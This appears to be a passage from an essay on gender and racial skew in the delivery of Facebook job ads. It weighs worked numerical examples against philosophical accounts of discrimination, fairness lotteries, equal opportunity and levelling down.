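| Split, men to women | Women's likelihood of seeing each ad, relative to men's | Jobs that go to women, out of 1,000 | Shortfall from an even split |
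|---|---|---|---|
| 52–48 | 0.92 | 480 | 20 |
| 60–40 | 0.67 | 400 | 100 |
| 90–10 | 0.11 | 100 | 400 |

The invented rates affect the loss per ad more than they affect women's share of the jobs. Women clicked on the real STEM ad only about once in 600 showings, which would cut the loss per ad to about a sixth. But if the employer kept advertising until it found a warehouse worker, women would still fill 40 percent of the vacancies. As long as men and women who see the ad are equally likely to end up in the job, their shares of the jobs match their shares of the audience.

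That assumption probably overstates the loss. If Meta's predictions are at least somewhat accurate, the 2,000 women it passed over would have clicked less often than the 8,000 it chose. Some of the 2,000 would have heard of the job from a friend or a job board, and some found other work.

### One ad, one employer or the whole market

If 1,000 employers each advertise one job, and skewed delivery lowers the chance that a woman gets each job by 10 percentage points, women as a group can expect to lose 100 jobs. If the same million women are eligible for all the jobs, each loses a one-in-10,000 chance of being hired. Someone who judges the ads one at a time will find almost no harm in any of them, despite the combined loss.

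Judging the market as a whole can also hide harm. Suppose 500 warehouses run ads that split 60–40 towards men, and 500 care homes run ads that split 60–40 towards women. If each employer hires one person and hiring follows the ad split, women get 500 of the 1,000 jobs. But if the warehouses pay $22 an hour and the care homes $15, the skew still shifts about $700,000 a year in wages from women to men, compared with an even split. A market-wide test would have to count pay as well as jobs.

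The employer and the platform should probably be judged by different tests. An employer controls only its own campaign and can't know what the other 999 are doing, so it seems fair to ask only whether its campaign was reasonable. The platform runs all 1,000 auctions and is the only party that could notice their combined effect.

Even so, the number of lost jobs can't be all that matters. A landlord who refuses a tenant because she is Black wrongs her even if an identical flat next door is available on the same terms. Philosophers disagree about what else matters, or whether anything else does.

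### Harm and priority to the worse off

In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen tries to explain the wrong by harm alone. On this account, an algorithm that treats groups differently without using group membership discriminates if the difference causes harm.

The warehouses hire 1,000 people however the ads are split, so skew changes only who gets the jobs. Thomsen calls this the "musical chairs" objection and gives the example of a university with 100 places and hundreds of applicants, where changing the admissions software can't reduce the number of people who lose out. Thomsen answers that the same loss hurts some people more than others. Missing a job is worse for someone with no savings, and past discrimination has left some groups with more people in that position. Unequal treatment can also hurt a whole group once people learn of it, through stigma, lost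 trust and the mistaken belief that the groups differ in ability.

By this test, a 52–48 split does little harm, since it shifts 20 of every 1,000 jobs and few people would feel insulted to learn of it. A 90–10 split shifts 400 and is lopsided enough to reinforce the belief that women don't belong in warehouses.

On a related view, priority to the worse off, a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it. If a job for a woman counted one and a half times as much as a job for a man, then compared with an even split, the 52–48 ads would be equivalent to losing 10 jobs in every 1,000, and the 90–10 ads to losing 200. But if most of the men had just lost factory work and most of the women already had jobs, the same skew would be an improvement. A person's sex is a poor guide to how badly off they are, so this view gives a platform more reason to steer job ads towards unemployed people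 than to balance them between men and women.

Binns, in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017), asks whether a fair model should give everyone an equal probability of a benefit or minimise harm to the least advantaged. In ad delivery these goals can directly conflict, because an auction that favoured the unemployed would deliberately give people very unequal chances of seeing an ad.

### Equal claims and equal chances

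The case for drawing lots for shelter beds came from John Broome, who argued in *Selecting people randomly* (1984) that utilitarianism, which adds up benefits, can't adequately explain when a random choice is the fair one. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) summarises the theory Broome went on to develop. In that theory, fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, and a weighted lottery substitutes for this when a good can't be divided. A claim is a duty that someone owes to the person herself. Meta may earn more by showing the ad to Daniel, which is a reason to show it to him but doesn't give him a claim.

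If men and women have equally strong claims to hear about the warehouse job, even a 52–48 split is slightly unfair. It gives each man a 1.04 percent chance of seeing the ad and each woman a 0.96 percent chance, which would be fair only if men's claims were about 8 percent stronger. A 90–10 split would be fair only if their claims were nine times as strong. On Broome's view, unfairness is a matter of degree, with no cutoff. But he allows other considerations to outweigh fairness, so a platform might reasonably leave a 52–48 split alone if closing the gap cost a lot.

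The argument is weakest on whether anyone has a claim to see an ad. Nobody owes Maria one, and if she has no claim, Broome's theory of fairness doesn't apply to how Meta distributes ads. Some critics consider this a flaw in the theory, because people can unfairly distribute things they don't owe anyone. A defender of Broome could reply that people have a claim to fair consideration for the job. An employer that lets software choose who hears of a vacancy has begun choosing among candidates before any of them apply. That seems the better answer for jobs and housing, where the law already recognises something like such a claim. It's less convincing for ads for things like business advice, where people aren't competing for anything.

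Fairness in this sense is also purely comparative. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's remark that fairness is perfectly achieved if all the candidates get the same amount, "or indeed none at all". By that standard, an ad that nobody sees is perfectly fair, so Broome's theory can't be a complete guide to ad delivery.

In *The equality of lotteries*, Saunders (2008) defends the use of a lottery to allot school places, which had caused an outcry in the English city of Brighton and Hove. Saunders argues that when claims are equal, a lottery is better than an auction because it keeps out unjust influences. Ad delivery is an auction, though the bidders are advertisers, not the people who might want the job. Maria's chance of seeing an ad for warehouse work falls when a cosmetics company bids for her attention, regardless of how strong her claim is to hear about the job.

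### Equal opportunity among people who want the job

If equality of opportunity requires only that anyone may apply and that the employer judges applicants on merit, the warehouse job meets that standard whether the ad's audience splits 52–48 or 90–10. This standard is hard to accept, because a vacancy that women never hear of isn't open to them in any useful sense.

John Rawls went further in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that people with the same abilities and the same willingness to use them should have the same prospects, whatever social position they start from. Rawls was writing about class, but the principle extends easily to sex and race. It sets a different baseline for job ads, because it compares only men and women who are equally able and willing to do the work. If men are 52 percent of that group, the ad's audience should be 52 percent men, and a 90–10 split would be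 right only if men were 90 percent of the group.

The paired job ads that Imana and colleagues ran on Facebook controlled roughly for ability, but not for willingness. Rawls's principle also concerns a person's prospects over a lifetime, so a single ad would matter little, but a labour market in which women regularly heard about fewer of the jobs they could do would clearly violate it.

### What an unequal audience expresses

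Hellman, in *Demeaning and Wrongful Discrimination*, a chapter of a 2008 book, argues that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans some of them, meaning that it treats them as having lower moral worth. In her view, whether an act demeans depends more on its context and history than on its motive. A manager who seats staff by race demeans some of them even if the seats are equally good, whereas seating them by surname probably demeans no one.

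This account suits software better than theories that look for a prejudiced state of mind, which software doesn't have. But it is harder to apply to ads, because nobody can see that an ad skipped Maria, whereas anyone who opened a newspaper in 1960 could see the separate help-wanted columns for men and women. Hellman doesn't require the victim to notice, but a skewed audience that no viewer can observe still expresses less than a printed column does. Once an auditor publishes the figures, people can interpret a company's choice to leave the skew in place.

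So the size of the gap matters only indirectly. A 90–10 split implies little about women's worth if it arose because shops outbid the warehouse for women's attention. A 52–48 split could demean women if the software ranked those who looked like mothers lower, though nobody could tell that from the split. A 90–10 split produced by software analysing a photograph, as seems to have happened with the lumber ads, is much more like the old columns. The college ads may be the clearest case, even with gaps of only about 7 points, because sending Black users towards for-profit colleges looks like a judgement about what kind of student they would make.

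*Moreau's Pluralism about Discrimination* (Hellman, 2020) describes three wrongs that Sophia Moreau identifies in *Faces of Inequality*: discrimination may unfairly subordinate people, take away deliberative freedom to which they are entitled, or deny them basic goods. Deliberative freedom is roughly the freedom to decide how to live without other people's assumptions about one's sex or race narrowing the choices. This describes well what happens to a woman who never gets to consider lumber work. But missing one ad barely narrows her choices, and a 52–48 split across every ad would leave nearly all of them in place.

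### Showing people what interests them

Platforms defend skew by saying that they show people the ads most likely to interest them, and that employers don't pay to reach people who will scroll past. On this view, a woman who doesn't want warehouse work gains nothing from an ad for it and misses whatever she would have seen instead.

The defence is quite strong in a simple numerical case. Suppose 30,000 of the million men and 20,000 of the million women would consider the warehouse job, and the platform can identify them perfectly. If the ad reaches 12,000 of these men and 8,000 of these women, every interested person has the same 40 percent chance of seeing it. If the platform had to reach 10,000 of each, an interested man's chance would fall to 33 percent and an interested woman's would rise to 50 percent. Requiring equal numbers would then be unfair to the men by Rawls's standard, and arguably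 by Broome's.

Platforms infer people's interest in an ad from their behaviour, which depends on what they have been able to do. If warehouses in a town hired few women for thirty years, women there would have had little reason to click on warehouse ads. Software that learns from those clicks will show them fewer such ads, fewer women will apply, and the next round of data will seem to confirm the prediction. Each prediction in this loop may be accurate, so better data alone won't break it.

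Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell distinguish two kinds of fairness measure in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. The first takes existing conditions as the standard and requires only that a model reproduce them equally well for each group. The second does not treat those conditions as neutral, so someone must decide which inequalities the model may carry forward. Matching an ad's audience to past clicks is a measure of the first kind, and equal exposure is one of the second. Wachter and her colleagues argue that European equality law aims to change unequal conditions, so a company using the first kind should justify it.

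A defender of relevance can fairly answer that a warehouse employer didn't cause thirty years of exclusion, and that women's present preferences are still their own. But showing the ad to a woman who isn't interested takes a second of her attention and costs the employer a cent or two, while hiding it from a woman who is interested may deprive her of a job. A platform that is unsure therefore has a reason to show more job ads than predicted interest would justify, at least where they displace ads for products such as shoes.

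Relevance is most persuasive as a reason to show or withhold an ad when it is based on what Maria herself has done. Showing her the warehouse ad serves her well if she has searched for forklift courses, and so does withholding it if she has hidden every warehouse ad she has seen. Relevance is least persuasive when the software gives her a lower score because of how people who resemble her behaved. Real systems use both kinds of evidence, and outsiders can't separate them.

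The defence that skew reflects interest can easily cover a 52–48 split, because small differences in interest between men and women are common. It covers a 90–10 split only if interested men outnumber interested women by nine to one, and somebody should have to show that they do. In Lambrecht and Tucker's survey, men and women were almost equally likely to say they would click on the STEM ad.

### When the same people miss every ad

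Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, ask whether an arbitrary decision wrongs the person it excludes. They take an arbitrary decision to be one that serves the decision-maker's own aims badly, as when a lender's software rejects good borrowers. They conclude that a single decision of this kind normally wrongs nobody. A borrower who complained would be claiming that the lender has a duty to pursue its own profits efficiently, which is an odd duty to owe an applicant. A lender can still wrong people by breaking a promise about its criteria or by acting on a bad reason such as race.

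By that reasoning, Maria has no complaint if a quirk in Meta's data keeps her from seeing one warehouse ad and the quirk isn't a proxy for her sex.

An arbitrary hiring rule does more harm when many employers apply it. Creel and Hellman imagine a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. An applicant without them can go to the next employer, unless thousands of employers use the same program or programs trained on the same data. In another of their examples, the few Williams College graduates in a training set happen to be bad employees. Software that picks up the pattern could reject Williams graduates across a whole industry, though the college has nothing to do with how well they work.

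Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule doesn't have one. The only justification for a rule that does predict good employees is that it helps the company, which may not be enough if the exclusion is broad. Creel and Hellman say how serious the exclusion is depends on how much of the market is closed to the person and how important the opportunity is. Jobs and loans rank high because they open up many other choices.

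Meta's auction is a system of this kind, since many employers use it at once, and the usual measures of skew would miss the problem. Suppose 100 warehouse ads each reach exactly 1 percent of the men and 1 percent of the women. Every audit would find parity. If the platform picks viewers afresh for each ad, 63 percent of people see at least one, but if it picks the same people every time, only 1 percent do. A 52–48 split that always leaves out the same women may therefore be worse than a 60–40 split that leaves out different women each time. A better measure would be the share of each group that saw no job ads over, say, a month, which a platform could calculate but an outside auditor couldn't.

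Creel and Hellman don't say how much exclusion is too much. They also don't explain in detail why it is wrong, but they point to several theories that would condemn it, including Amartya Sen's on people's capabilities and Elizabeth Anderson's on social hierarchy. Not being shown an ad is milder than being rejected, because Maria can still search a job board. How much milder depends on whether she would think to look for warehouse work without seeing an ad for it.

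Their remedy is to choose at random among several models that perform about equally well but reject different people, much like the partial lotteries for shelter beds. An ad platform could do the same by rotating its prediction models. Its advertisers would lose little, and a woman whom one model always scores low would sometimes be scored by a different one.

### Equality that helps nobody

A rule that requires equal exposure also permits levelling down, which seems to have happened to some of the ads that Meta's system corrected.

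Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, find that many fairness methods level down too. They attribute this to defining fairness only as a small gap between groups, which commits a designer to strict egalitarianism without any argument for it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit popularized the underlying objection. If equality is good in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, because it would remove the inequality between them and the blind. Thomsen applies the same reasoning to software that diagnoses tumours correctly for 99 percent of majority patients and 95 percent of minority patients. If the software can't be made more accurate for minority patients, the only way to close the gap is to misdiagnose more majority patients. Thomsen sees no reason at all to do that, and concludes that unequal accuracy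 can't be what makes such software bad.

Some egalitarians, including Larry Temkin, accept that levelling down is better in one respect but hold that it can still be much worse overall. Thomsen doubts that this defence works for parity rules, because these egalitarians care about how people's whole lives compare, while a parity rule treats a gap the same whichever group is ahead.

A different reply works well for jobs, because hearing about a vacancy is worth more when fewer rivals hear about it. If the warehouse will hire exactly one person, and the platform hides the ad from 4,000 of the 12,000 men, the chance that a woman gets the job rises from 40 percent to 50 percent, even though no more women have seen the ad. So levelling down exposure can improve women's job prospects. The same is true of an ad for a single apartment. But hiding an ad from one group does nothing for the other if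 the ad is for food benefits, or for a loan that the bank will give to everybody who qualifies. Even for jobs, hiding the ad means that the employer loses applicants and 4,000 men lose information, so reaching more women is clearly better where the money exists.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down is sometimes justified, but they think a designer should have to argue for it. Equal treatment can also be insulting. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court upheld the decision of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public pools after courts had ordered it to desegregate them. The closure applied equally to Black and white residents, but on Hellman's view it could demean Black residents as much as segregation had.

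Their alternative is to require a minimum rate for every group instead of an equal rate. For ads, a regulator might require that at least 1 percent of the eligible members of each group see the ad. The warehouse would have to reach 2,000 more women but would have no reason to show the ad to fewer men. A minimum rate also protects small groups better than the 10-point limit in Meta's settlement.

With a fixed budget, though, the difference mostly disappears. If the employer can afford only 20,000 viewers, it can reach 1 percent of a million men and 1 percent of a million women only by reaching 10,000 of each, which is parity again. A minimum of 0.9 percent allows 11,000 men and 9,000 women, which is the same as tolerating a 55–45 split. Small campaigns couldn't meet either minimum, since even 0.9 percent of two million people is 18,000.

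A minimum makes more sense for the platform than for each ad. A regulator could require, for example, that a fixed share of female and of male job seekers see at least one job ad a month. That would help people who otherwise see no job ads, without punishing an employer for a small budget or a 52–48 split. Someone would still have to choose the share, and Meta would have to identify job seekers without relying on the clicks that caused the problem.
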